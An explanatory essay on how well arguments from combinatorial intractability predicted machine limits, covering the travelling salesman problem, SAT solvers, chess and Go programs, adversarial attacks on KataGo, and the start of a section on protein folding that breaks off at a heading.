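# How well arguments from combinatorial intractability have predicted the limits of machine capability

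## What does it mean to say that a problem is intractable for a machine?

Computer scientists call a problem intractable when a machine could solve it in principle, but the time or memory needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that large cases can't be solved in practice. The cause is usually combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. Examples include planning a delivery route, choosing a move in a board game and looking for a mathematical proof. Each task takes a few lines to describe, but its search space, the set of all candidate solutions, positions or configurations, is enormous.

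An intractability argument is an inference from the size of a search space, a hardness proof or the amount of computation an exact simulation would need to a limit on what machines can do. Writers have made such arguments about chess and Go, the shapes of proteins, the weather, chemistry, mathematics and codebreaking, and more recently about advanced AI as a whole. The predicted limit can be wrong even when the mathematics is sound. Explaining why requires a few ideas from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the resources needed to solve a problem, such as time and memory, grow with its size.

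### Exponential growth and the travelling salesman

The standard illustration is the travelling salesman problem (TSP): given a list of cities and the distances between them, find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. With 20 cities and a fixed starting point, the other 19 can come in any order, which gives 19! (19 × 18 × 17 × ... × 1) possible orders. Each tour appears twice in that count, once in each direction, so there are 19!/2 different tours, about 6 × 10¹⁶. A computer that checked a billion tours a second would take roughly two years to check them all.

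One more city multiplies the work by 20, so the two years become nearly 39. At 25 cities the same computer would need about ten million years, and at 28 cities more than ten times the age of the universe. Faster hardware hardly helps, since a machine a thousand times as fast could finish 22 cities within the original two years, but not 23.

If the work a task requires grows with the square of its size, doubling the input multiplies the work by four, which is manageable. Complexity theorists draw their main line between polynomial growth like this and faster growth, such as exponential. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a machine can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. Computational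 Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can check a proposed group in a moment by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Each of those problems can be translated into it, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all of them. A problem that is NP-hard and also belongs to NP is NP-complete. The original example is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Stephen Cook proved SAT NP-complete in 1971, as Vardi (2014) recounts. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard, and the yes-or-no version, which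 asks whether there is a tour shorter than a given length, is NP-complete. No fast general method is known for any of these problems. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026.

### What a hardness proof leaves open

A proof that a problem is NP-hard concerns worst-case hardness, which means that every method is slow on at least some inputs. The proof does not establish how common those inputs are or whether they arise in practice. Malik and Zhang (2009), writing about programs that solve SAT, pointed to the "non-adversarial nature of practical instances", meaning that the formulas engineers need to solve were not designed to defeat the solver. Average-case hardness is a stronger property, which means that randomly drawn inputs are hard. Cryptography needs it because a cipher that resisted attack only under a few rare keys would protect almost nobody.

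Many hardness proofs also apply only to exact answers. Nobody knows the shortest tour of a map of 2,079,471 stars, but William Cook and Keld Helsgaun have a tour that they can prove is at most 0.00074% longer than the shortest. University of Waterloo's *gaia2079471* compares this to a drive from New York to Los Angeles that is within half a city block of the best route. Few users of a route would pay for so small an improvement. For some problems, however, including finding the largest group of mutual friends, theorists have proved that even a rough approximation is NP-hard.

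A third gap lies between a method that must work on every input and one suited to the inputs that occur. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, gives the example of sorting. A general method that sorts n items by comparing them takes on the order of n log n steps, but a specialised method can sort ordinary numbers or strings in a number of steps proportional to n. The essay also lists other ways around a hardness result, such as accepting a small chance of error or changing the task. For example, a warehouse owner who paints lines on the floor no longer needs a robot that can find its way as a person does.

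### How a computer can solve an 85,900-city tour

The TSP shows how large these gaps can be. The largest problem in TSPLIB, a standard collection of test cases, has 85,900 cities. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* traces it to a chip-design application at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. In 2005 and 2006, a team using the Concorde program found the shortest tour and proved that no other was shorter.

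Concorde starts with a very good tour from a separate search program, which offers no guarantees, and tries to prove, without listing every tour, that none is shorter. Each link e between two cities has a length cₑ and a variable xₑ, which equals 1 if the tour uses the link and 0 if it does not. The length of the tour is the sum of cₑxₑ over all links. Every tour has exactly two links at each city, so the variables for the links at each city must add up to 2. Concorde then relaxes the problem by letting each xₑ take any value between 0 and 1, including fractions. The result is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve well even at great size. Every real tour satisfies the linear program's conditions, so no tour can be shorter than its minimum.

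That minimum is too low at first, because a set of fractional links or separate loops can be shorter than any real tour. The solver therefore adds rules, called cutting planes, that every tour obeys but the current answer breaks. For example, the links between any group of cities and the rest must add up to at least 2, because a tour has to enter and leave the group. Each new rule can raise the lower bound. When progress stalls, the solver splits the remaining tours into two sets, such as those that use a certain link and those that do not, and works on each separately. It discards any set whose lower bound shows that it cannot contain a better tour than the best one found so far.

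*Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) presents a computer-checkable proof that a tour of length 142,382,641 is the shortest possible. A set of 18,312 inequalities gave a lower bound of 142,381,678.2 on the length of any tour. The gap between the two figures was small enough for the checking program to rule out all but 265,259 of the 3.7 billion possible links between cities. The remaining possible tours were then split into sets, and the lower bound in every remaining set exceeded 142,382,640. Since all lengths are whole numbers, no tour can be shorter than 142,382,641. The original computation used more than 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines, while the check took about 569 hours.

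This shows that the number of cities is a poor guide to the difficulty of the TSP, though it doesn't make the problem easy. The table compares the 85,900-city tour with the road-map tours in the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, whose processor times are rough estimates, and with the star tour in the university's *hyg109399*.

| Tour | Stops | Solved | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
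| Chip-design points | 85,900 | 2006 | over 136 years |
| US historic sites | 49,603 | 2016 | 231 years |
| Stars | 109,399 | 2017 | 128 days |
| UK pubs | 49,687 | 2018 | 250 years |
| Dutch monuments | 57,912 | 2021 | 97 years |
| Japanese shops | 40,426 | 2024 | 43 years |
| South Korean bars | 81,998 | 2025 | 44 years |

Some of the drop between the British pubs and the Korean bars came from spending more effort on cutting planes and on choosing each split. The number of subproblems fell from 557,271 to 2,121. The team says it may have been lucky with this one map and cannot run enough trials to find out. None of the drop came from a better worst-case guarantee. The best general algorithms for the TSP still take roughly 2ⁿ steps, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and for 81,998 stops that is a number with more than 24,000 digits.

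The Korean computation also shows that finding a good answer can take far less time than finding one and proving it optimal. Within about an hour of receiving the data, Helsgaun had a tour less than 0.1% longer than the optimum. By the next day he had the optimal tour, but nobody yet knew it was optimal. The whole project took three months, most of it devoted to the proof.

### Satisfiability in industry

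SAT has a similar history, with wider commercial use. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, so for a million variables the number of assignments is about 300,000 digits long. Yet *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) reports that modern solvers routinely handle real-world formulas with millions of variables and clauses. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) gives the example of engineers using such solvers to help validate parts of Intel's Core i7 processor.

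Most of these programs use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. If it reaches a contradiction, it traces which choices caused it, adds a clause to the formula that forbids that combination, and backs up to try something else. One new clause can rule out a vast number of assignments the solver has not yet tried.

SAT solvers can need exponential time on random formulas. *Scale-Free Random SAT Instances* (2017) reports that solvers that do well on industrial formulas do badly on random ones, and vice versa. A "typical" formula can therefore mean one from a chip designer or one drawn at random, and the two are very different. The success of SAT solvers is evidence only about the chip designer's formulas.

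Researchers have not settled why industrial formulas are easy. One popular explanation was community structure, meaning that the variables fall into clusters with many links inside each cluster and few between them. Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) proved in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that SAT remains NP-hard for formulas with good community structure. They also proved that one family of random formulas, built to imitate industrial ones, is hard for these solvers when it has relatively few communities. Community structure alone therefore cannot explain why industrial formulas are easy. Vardi conceded that researchers did not understand why the solvers' heuristics worked so well. This weakens the optimistic case, because without an explanation nobody can predict which new problems will be easy.

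Practice has nonetheless changed how specialists teach the subject. In a famous cartoon from Garey and Johnson's 1979 textbook on NP-completeness, an employee tells his boss that he cannot find a fast algorithm, but neither can a crowd of well-known computer scientists. In *AI and Intro Theory*, an October 2025 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reads the cartoon as advice to give up after proving a problem NP-complete, which he no longer accepts. Good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical instances of satisfiability, integer programming and the TSP, so he treats a proof of NP-completeness as the point at which to start trying other approaches.

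### Three kinds of argument and the step they share

Intractability arguments start from different kinds of fact, and the facts differ in strength.

Counting the search space is the weakest way to start, because size alone does not measure difficulty. People have often cited such counts as if it did, for example that Go has more legal positions than the observable universe has atoms. A large space stops a machine from solving a problem only if the space has no structure that the machine can use. A list of 20 names has 20! possible orders, 40 times the number of tours through 20 cities, yet a computer can alphabetize it with fewer than a hundred comparisons.

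A proof of worst-case hardness is a firmer basis for a forecast because, provided that P and NP differ, it applies to every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. But as described above, the proof concerns exact answers on all inputs, while the forecast is usually about good answers on some of them.

The third approach is to estimate how much computation an exact simulation would need, where "exact" means computing a system's behaviour from its governing equations without learned shortcuts. In quantum mechanics, a full description of n particles with two states each takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The writer Ramez Naam, whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length, used estimates of this kind to argue against a sudden leap in machine intelligence. He observed that chemists have trillions of times more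 computing power per dollar than they had in the 1950s, but their calculations are still hard.

Written out in full, the inference has the same shape in each case:

1. The search space is huge, or the problem is provably hard, or an exact simulation costs too much.
2. To do the task well, a machine must search that space, solve the problem exactly in every case, or run that simulation.
3. So there is a cap on how well machines can perform. In its most general form the cap is a capability ceiling, a claimed upper limit on what any AI system, however advanced, could do.

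Authors often leave the second step unstated, and it is frequently false. In February 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities, which is about how long it would take to check every tour at a billion a second. Cook replied that his iMac solved the problem in 0.005 seconds, so the newspaper's estimate was too high by a factor of six trillion. *Bill Cook, the TSP, Quantum Computing, and a New World Record* (Grötschel, 2023) describes this exchange and a similar claim from 2021, when two German newspapers printed an article calling for public support for quantum computing, which said that 20 stops would take many hundreds of years. Such claims assume that checking tours one by one is the only way to solve the problem, as the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* explains.

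The second step can also be true. Solvers that work well on industrial SAT formulas do fail on random ones, and cryptographers try to build problems with no structure an attacker could use. Each case needs its own evidence about whether the difficulty can be avoided.

### How to judge a prediction

An intractability argument contains several claims that can be right or wrong separately. A fair assessment must therefore check whether the theorem was true or the count correct, whether machines stayed below the predicted practical limit, and whether the forecaster's date, if there was one, was right.

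The count behind the 22-city claim was correct, but the practical bound was false on the day the newspaper printed it. A theoretical limit can also be refuted without changing what computers can do in practice. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any algorithm for SAT must be. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in the memory of any computer.

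A forecast of a practical bound has to be judged by the standard of success it used. Someone who said that no machine would produce a provably shortest tour of two million stars has been right so far, but someone who said that no machine would produce a good tour was wrong. If the standard can change after the event, a defender can excuse almost any prediction by requiring a provably optimal solution, and a critic can dismiss a correct one by accepting a good solution instead.

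A forecaster can be right about what the machines of the day cannot do and badly wrong about how long those limits will last, so we need to judge dates separately. A forecast of "not for a century" is wrong if a machine does the task after 20 years, even if every expert at the time of the forecast thought the task hopeless. "Never" is wrong if a machine ever does the task, but no amount of waiting can prove it right. "Not for the foreseeable future" gives no date, so we cannot count it as right or wrong about timing.

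## Did combinatorial explosion keep machines from mastering chess and Go?

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the world's strongest Go players in 2016. No machine could examine every line of play in either game, and people had often given that as a reason programs were weak or would stay weak for a very long time. Programs now play both games far better than any human, but still not perfectly.

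### Shannon's number and what he concluded from it

The best-known estimate of the number of possible chess games comes from Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 10³ possibilities. A game of 40 such pairs gives (10³)⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, lines of play, a figure now known as the Shannon number. He wrote that a machine examining one line every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. This was an understatement, as the calculation gives about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years. He also considered a dictionary listing the right move for every position, which would need around 10⁴³ entries.

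Shannon concluded only that perfect chess was impractical. He wanted a program that played about as well as a good human, and such a program does not have to follow each line to the end of the game. It can look a few moves ahead and then estimate who is winning with a formula such as

f = 9(Q − Q′) + 5(R − R′) + 3(B − B′ + N − N′) + (P − P′) + ...

The letters count White's queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, and the primed letters count Black's. Other terms, with small weights, cover features such as mobility and weak pawns. The program chooses White's move by a procedure called minimax, which works backwards from these estimates. It assumes that Black will always pick the reply with the lowest score, so it picks the move whose worst outcome has the highest score. If White has three moves, and Black's strongest replies leave scores of +1, −7 and −6, White plays the first.

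In the same paper, Shannon describes an older argument that confused good play with perfect play. In the 19th century, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a touring chess "automaton" must have a person hidden inside because it sometimes lost, and a real machine would win every game. Poe was right about the hidden person, but Shannon called his reasoning a non sequitur because a machine that wins occasionally is much easier to build than one that always wins.

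### The Lighthill report and its critics

By the early 1970s combinatorial explosion had become an argument about AI as a whole. Britain's Science Research Council had asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to survey AI research. AI researchers had achieved much less than they had hoped, and in the *Lighthill Report*, Lighthill (1973) singled out one general cause, a "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion quickly cancelled any gain from faster computers. Programs that learned to recognise speech seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits. He admired Terry Winograd's program, which could converse about a table of toy blocks, but thought the explosion would prevent its methods from being extended to a much wider subject.

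Lighthill used chess as a test case. After 25 years of work, the best programs played like an experienced amateur at an English county club, and masters beat them easily. Their limited success came from hand-written evaluation functions, while the computer contributed speed. He added that researchers did not then consider learning programs applicable to chess. Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly as a result of the report, according to Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society.

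John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" ordinarily means a device for reducing it. He conceded that some people had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics in theorem proving. He thought that in chess, the rules that decide which lines a program examines mattered more than the evaluation function that Lighthill had emphasised. But he did not expect faster search alone to produce a master. He thought that would require programs that could represent and recognise the patterns behind "chess ideas". He also lost a £250 bet on better programs by 1978.

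The former civil servant Martin Lam returned to the dispute in *Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990). He judged that Lighthill had probably been right more often than wrong, but had underestimated how far specialist knowledge and programming short cuts could reduce a search. His main example was XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers. Together with a companion program, XCON handled more than 30,000 components with 20,000 to 30,000 rules. Lam wrote that the explosion still limited what programs could do, but that programmers had pushed back the limits.

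Lighthill was fairly accurate about dates. He declined to speculate beyond the year 2000, and he correctly reported a general view that nobody would build a broad, self-organising system with a large knowledge base in the 20th century. His explanation was weaker, because combinatorial explosion defeats only the methods that have to go through the combinations. He knew that heuristics avoided this problem, but he believed that people had to supply them, and he counted that as a setback for AI. The later history of Go contradicts his belief that heuristics had to come from people.

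### Deep Blue

Forecasts about chess were wrong in both directions. In 1957 Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, predicted that a computer would surpass humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty. At a computing conference in 1984, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, expert panellists disagreed about whether a machine would ever beat the best human. The chess master David Levy was more accurate. In 1968 he bet McCarthy and another AI researcher £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and won. He recalls in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* that he later named 1997 as the year a program would first defeat a reigning champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997.

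Deep Blue was a much faster version of what Shannon had described. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of its designers, explains in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that its 480 custom chips examined about 200 million positions a second. It typically looked 12 plies (moves by one player) ahead in every line and 40 or more in selected ones. Its judgement of any single position was probably no better than a middling amateur's. Search made up for this, because each extra ply added 200 to 300 rating points to a program of this type, a gap at which the stronger side wins about four games in five.

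A method called alpha-beta pruning made searching to that depth practical. Suppose the program has found that move A gives it an advantage, and then finds a reply to move B that gives the opponent at least a draw. It can drop B without examining the other replies, because B is worse than A. Pruning never changes the result of a search to a given depth, but it cuts the effective number of choices per turn to about its square root. A search of twelve plies with 38 moves at each would cover about 10¹⁹ positions, and alpha-beta pruning reduces this to about 4 billion.

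Deep Blue showed that a machine could beat the best human player while searching only a tiny part of the game. Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997) put its search at about 18 billion positions in an average three-minute move, and Hsu's figure of 200 million a second would give twice as many. Both numbers are negligible compared with 10¹²⁰ lines of play. Deep Blue's win also went against McCarthy's expectation that master-level chess would need explicit patterns.

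The result was much weaker evidence about intelligence in general, or about other games. McCarthy himself was unimpressed by the method. His review *AI as Sport* (1997) treated the amount of computing Deep Blue needed as a measure of how poorly researchers understood the principles of AI. Deep Blue's approach also relied on the fact that adding up the pieces in chess gives a quick and roughly correct idea of who is ahead. Critics soon pointed to Go, where this doesn't work.

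### Why forecasters thought Go would take a century

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. They try to surround territory and can capture opposing stones by surrounding them. There are about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. A player has roughly 250 moves available at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, which gives 250¹⁵⁰, or about 10³⁶⁰, lines of play. Journalists have often confused the number of positions with the number of lines of play. The 10³⁶⁰ figure is an estimate for games of typical length, and the number of all legal games is far larger.

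Two months after Deep Blue's victory, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) explained why Go would be different from chess. Even after pruning, a Go computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go". The astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer", and that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of practice.

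The article also gave a better reason for pessimism than the size of the tree. Even a machine that could search 14 moves ahead would gain little, because it could not evaluate the final positions. A single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies, and strong players judge this by recognising patterns they find hard to describe. Fotland's program contained about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, and it was still weak. Levy predicted that programs would not reach world-champion level until about 2035, reasoning that programmers could not extract experts' knowledge if the experts could not explain why one position was better than another.

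Results on small boards support this diagnosis. A 9 × 9 Go board has about 10³⁸ positions, fewer than chess. Yet *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, a 2014 IEEE Spectrum article by Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto, rates programs as superhuman at chess but only level with the best professionals at 9 × 9 Go. If the size of the search space had been the main obstacle, programs should have mastered 9 × 9 Go before chess.

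Hsu disagreed with nearly everyone, predicting in a 2007 *IEEE Spectrum* article that a machine would play Go at world-champion strength within ten years, using the same brute-force approach as Deep Blue. He expected stronger pruning to shrink the tree, and the program to store its conclusions about local fights and reuse them. His gut feeling was that searching a trillion positions a second would be enough. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* in 2014 that he thought it would take perhaps ten years, although he disliked making predictions. By then Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional, but only with a head start of four stones.

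The table compares these forecasts with the actual wait until March 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | 1997 | 100 years or more | about 19 years |
| Levy | after 1994 | around 2035 | less than 22 years |
| Hsu | 2007 | within 10 years, by brute force | about 9 years, by another method |
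| Coulom | 2014 | perhaps 10 years | about 2 years |

Hut conceded the point at once. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," he wrote in an email that the Deccan Herald reprinted from the New York Times in 2016. Hsu predicted the right date but the wrong method. AlphaGo did not win by searching a trillion positions a second, although the match did not prove that brute force would have failed, since nobody built Hsu's machine. Fotland was right that Go needed something other than exhaustive search, but he did not see how close the alternative was. In January 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, he and Schaeffer told Scientific American, in *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, that they expected Lee to win.

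### How AlphaGo avoided exhaustive search

The first part of the answer was Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers adopted from about 2005. In its simplest form, the program judges a position by playing many games from it to the end with random legal moves and counting the wins. If random games after move A end in victory 73% of the time, and those after move B only 54%, A looks better. The program needs no formula for evaluating unfinished positions. It also plays more random games from the moves that have done well so far, so it searches promising lines more deeply than others. This took programs from weak play to strong amateur level, but Schaeffer and his co-authors wrote in IEEE Spectrum that progress then slowed.

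Random games are a crude guide because most of the moves in them are absurd. AlphaGo replaced much of the randomness with neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers that a computer tunes on examples. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) had already trained such a network on records of professional games, and it predicted the expert's move in 55% of positions. It also beat GnuGo, a traditional search program, in 97% of games without looking ahead.

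*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo in full. The program used a policy network to reduce the breadth of its search and a value network to reduce the depth. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, so the program can mostly ignore moves that no strong player would consider. The value network estimates who will win from a position, so the program can stop searching long before the end of the game. The policy network first learned from about 30 million positions in human games and then improved by playing against itself. The value network learned from 30 million self-play games, which took a week on 50 graphics processors according to the *AlphaGo tutorial slides*. The slides call it the first strong evaluation function for Go, something people had previously thought impossible.

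For each move a in a position s, the search keeps three numbers. P(s,a) is the policy network's probability for the move, N(s,a) is how many times the search has tried it, and Q(s,a) is the average result of those trials, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program then repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the move with the highest value of Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)), and does so again at each position it reaches, until it arrives at one it has not yet examined. N(s) is the total number of trials from position s, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores.
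2. It adds that position to the tree and asks the policy network for the probabilities of the moves there.
3. It asks the value network who is likely to win. The 2016 version averaged this estimate with the result of one quick simulated game.
4. It goes back along the path, adding one to each N and updating each Q.

When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average result, which may rest on only a few trials.

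The formula balances moves that have done well against moves the search has rarely tried. Suppose c is 1 and the program has made 100 trials from a position. Move A has probability 0.4, 60 trials and an average of 0.10, so it scores 0.10 + 0.4 × 10/61, or about 0.17. Move B has probability 0.1, 3 trials and an average of 0.05, so it scores 0.05 + 0.1 × 10/4 = 0.30, and the search tries B next. An untried move with probability 0.001 and a starting average of 0 scores 0.01, so the program will probably never explore it or any of its continuations.

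This procedure doesn't guarantee the best move. If the policy network gives a brilliant move a tiny probability, the search may miss it, and if the value network misjudges a type of position, more search may not correct the error in time. But the computation needed to choose a move now depends on how good the networks are rather than on the number of possible games, and positions from real games are regular enough for a network to learn from a small sample.

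### AlphaGo and its successors

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. It had also won 494 of 495 games against other programs. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, it beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in a three-game match in May 2017.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, the next version, which learned without human examples. It began with random play and knew only the rules. It used a single network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and it dropped the simulated games. After each self-play game, it adjusted the network to give higher probabilities to the moves the search had preferred and to bring its value estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network made the search better, and the better search produced better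 training examples. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Lighthill had regarded heuristics as stored human experience, but AlphaGo Zero developed its own through self-play.

A more general version, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with the same algorithm. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program, examined 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero won their 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. In Go it examined about 16,000 positions a second, about 60 million times fewer than Hsu had thought sufficient.

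At a minute per move, that rate comes to roughly a million positions each move, or about 70 million over the program's half of a 150-turn game. This is around one in every 3 × 10¹⁶² legal positions. Including the search done during training hardly changes the comparison, since AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games, with 1,600 search steps for each move, add up to something like 10¹² positions.

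AlphaZero also partly overcame the limits that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell saw in AlphaGo. After the Lee match she pointed out that AlphaGo recognised only patterns on Go boards, could not generalise even to a similar game with different rules, and needed millions of examples where a person seems to need a few. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. But AlphaZero still needed a separately trained network for each game, and millions of practice games, so Mitchell's criticism about the number of examples still applied.

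Hidden information makes the problem harder, because the value of a move depends on what each player believes about cards or pieces they cannot see. It has not kept machines below human level either. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit poker in 2019. In Stratego, a board game in which players conceal the ranks of their pieces, the game tree has about 10⁵³⁵ states, far more than the usual estimate for Go. DeepMind's DeepNash reached human expert level at Stratego in 2022 but did not surpass the best players. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota et al., 2025) reports a program that is far stronger than the top humans and cost only a few thousand dollars to train.

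### Playing well and solving

Solving a game means proving what happens when both sides play perfectly, and having a strategy that achieves that result. Shannon joked that two players with unlimited intellects would survey the pieces, and then either they would agree to a draw or one would resign. Nobody yet knows which outcome is correct for chess, or for Go on a full-size board.

Machines have solved smaller games. In 2007 Schaeffer's team proved that checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, is a draw. The proof took only about 10¹⁴ calculations, far fewer than the number of positions. A program solved Go on a 5 × 5 board in 2002. In chess, computers can now look up a perfect move in something like Shannon's dictionary, but only for positions with at most seven pieces. His 1950 conclusion that a
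 dictionary of all positions is impractical still holds for the full game with 32 pieces.

In 1983 J. M. Robson proved that deciding who wins from a given Go position on an n × n board, under one common set of rules, is complete for exponential time. Any method that always gives the right answer must therefore take exponentially long on some positions as the board grows. This is stronger than a proof of NP-hardness, because it does not depend on the unproved assumption that P and NP differ. AlphaGo does not contradict the theorem, because it gives good answers on a board of one size, while the theorem concerns exact answers on ever larger boards. Robson's proof did not imply that no machine could beat a professional, since professionals can't solve arbitrary positions on huge boards either.

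### Superhuman programs that lose to simple tricks

Go programs that play very well on average can still fail badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available successor to AlphaZero that is much stronger than any human. The program was trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength.

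The attacker won by exploiting a flaw in KataGo's play, not by playing good Go. In its most effective attack, it lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then slowly surrounds KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo's stones form a closed loop, which it wrongly treats as safe until it is too late to save them. The attack also worked on other top programs that the attacker had never trained against, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

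The fault lies in the learned evaluation, which is unreliable on a kind of position that seldom came up in self-play. Combinatorial explosion is not the cause. A competent human can see that the loop is in danger, so the position is not too complex to judge. A program can therefore be superhuman against ordinary opponents and still have no guarantee of beating one that looks for its mistakes.

The flaw has been difficult to remove. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had added examples of the trick to its training, but a newly trained attacker still won 91% of games. Repeated rounds of training against fresh attackers brought this down to 81%. When a vision transformer replaced the usual kind of network, the attacker won 78%. Each defence stopped some known attacks, but none withstood an attacker trained against it. Most of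 the successful new attacks were variations on the same loop.

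## Did Levinthal's paradox and hardness proofs limit the prediction of protein structure?

Four years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind had a comparable success in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Many proteins fold by themselves into a compact shape, which determines what they do. Reading a protein's sequence is cheap, but measuring its shape is slow and laborious. Biologists know over 200 million protein sequences, while the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, holds only about 200,000, according to the Nobel Committee for Chemistry's *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (2024). For half a century, researchers tried to compute the shape from the sequence instead.

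Two intractability arguments suggested that attempts to predict protein structure might never succeed. The older one goes back to the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal and starts from the number of shapes a protein chain could take. The other starts from proofs in the 1990s that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard. But in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the structures in a blind test about as accurately as experiments measure them.

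### Levinthal's count

Levinthal's paradox is the contrast between how many shapes a protein could take and how quickly it folds. In the usual version, each link between neighbouring amino acids can take three positions, so a chain with 100 links has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. A protein that tried 10¹³ of them every second would need about 10²⁷ years to try them all, yet real proteins often fold in seconds or less.

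The number of possible shapes depends heavily on the assumptions. For a chain of 100 amino acids, Encyclopedia.pub gives a range from 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) to 100¹⁰⁰ (10²⁰⁰), depending on how many positions each amino acid can take. In *How to Fold Graciously*, Levinthal (1969) estimated 10³⁰⁰ shapes for a chain of 150 amino acids, and added that a protein that folds in a few seconds could try at most about 10⁸ of them. The assumptions hardly affect his conclusion, since even 2¹⁰⁰ shapes would take four billion years to try at the rate above.

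Levinthal's argument was about how proteins fold in nature, and he did not claim that computers could never predict their shape. He reasoned that proteins cannot be searching at random, so something must guide them. He suggested that short stretches of the chain quickly form stable local structures, which then determine how the rest folds. In *Are There Pathways for Protein Folding* (1968), he called such a sequence of events a pathway.

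He also doubted that the final shape must have the lowest energy, since a chain might settle into the first deep energy well it reached and stay there. If the final shape did have the lowest energy, he thought the reason would be evolution, not physical chemistry. As evidence that the route matters, he described a mutant bacterial enzyme that formed only below 37°C but, once formed, survived heating to 90°C. The evidence was indirect because the slowest step in forming the enzyme was joining two chains, not folding one.

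### How a small bias removes the paradox

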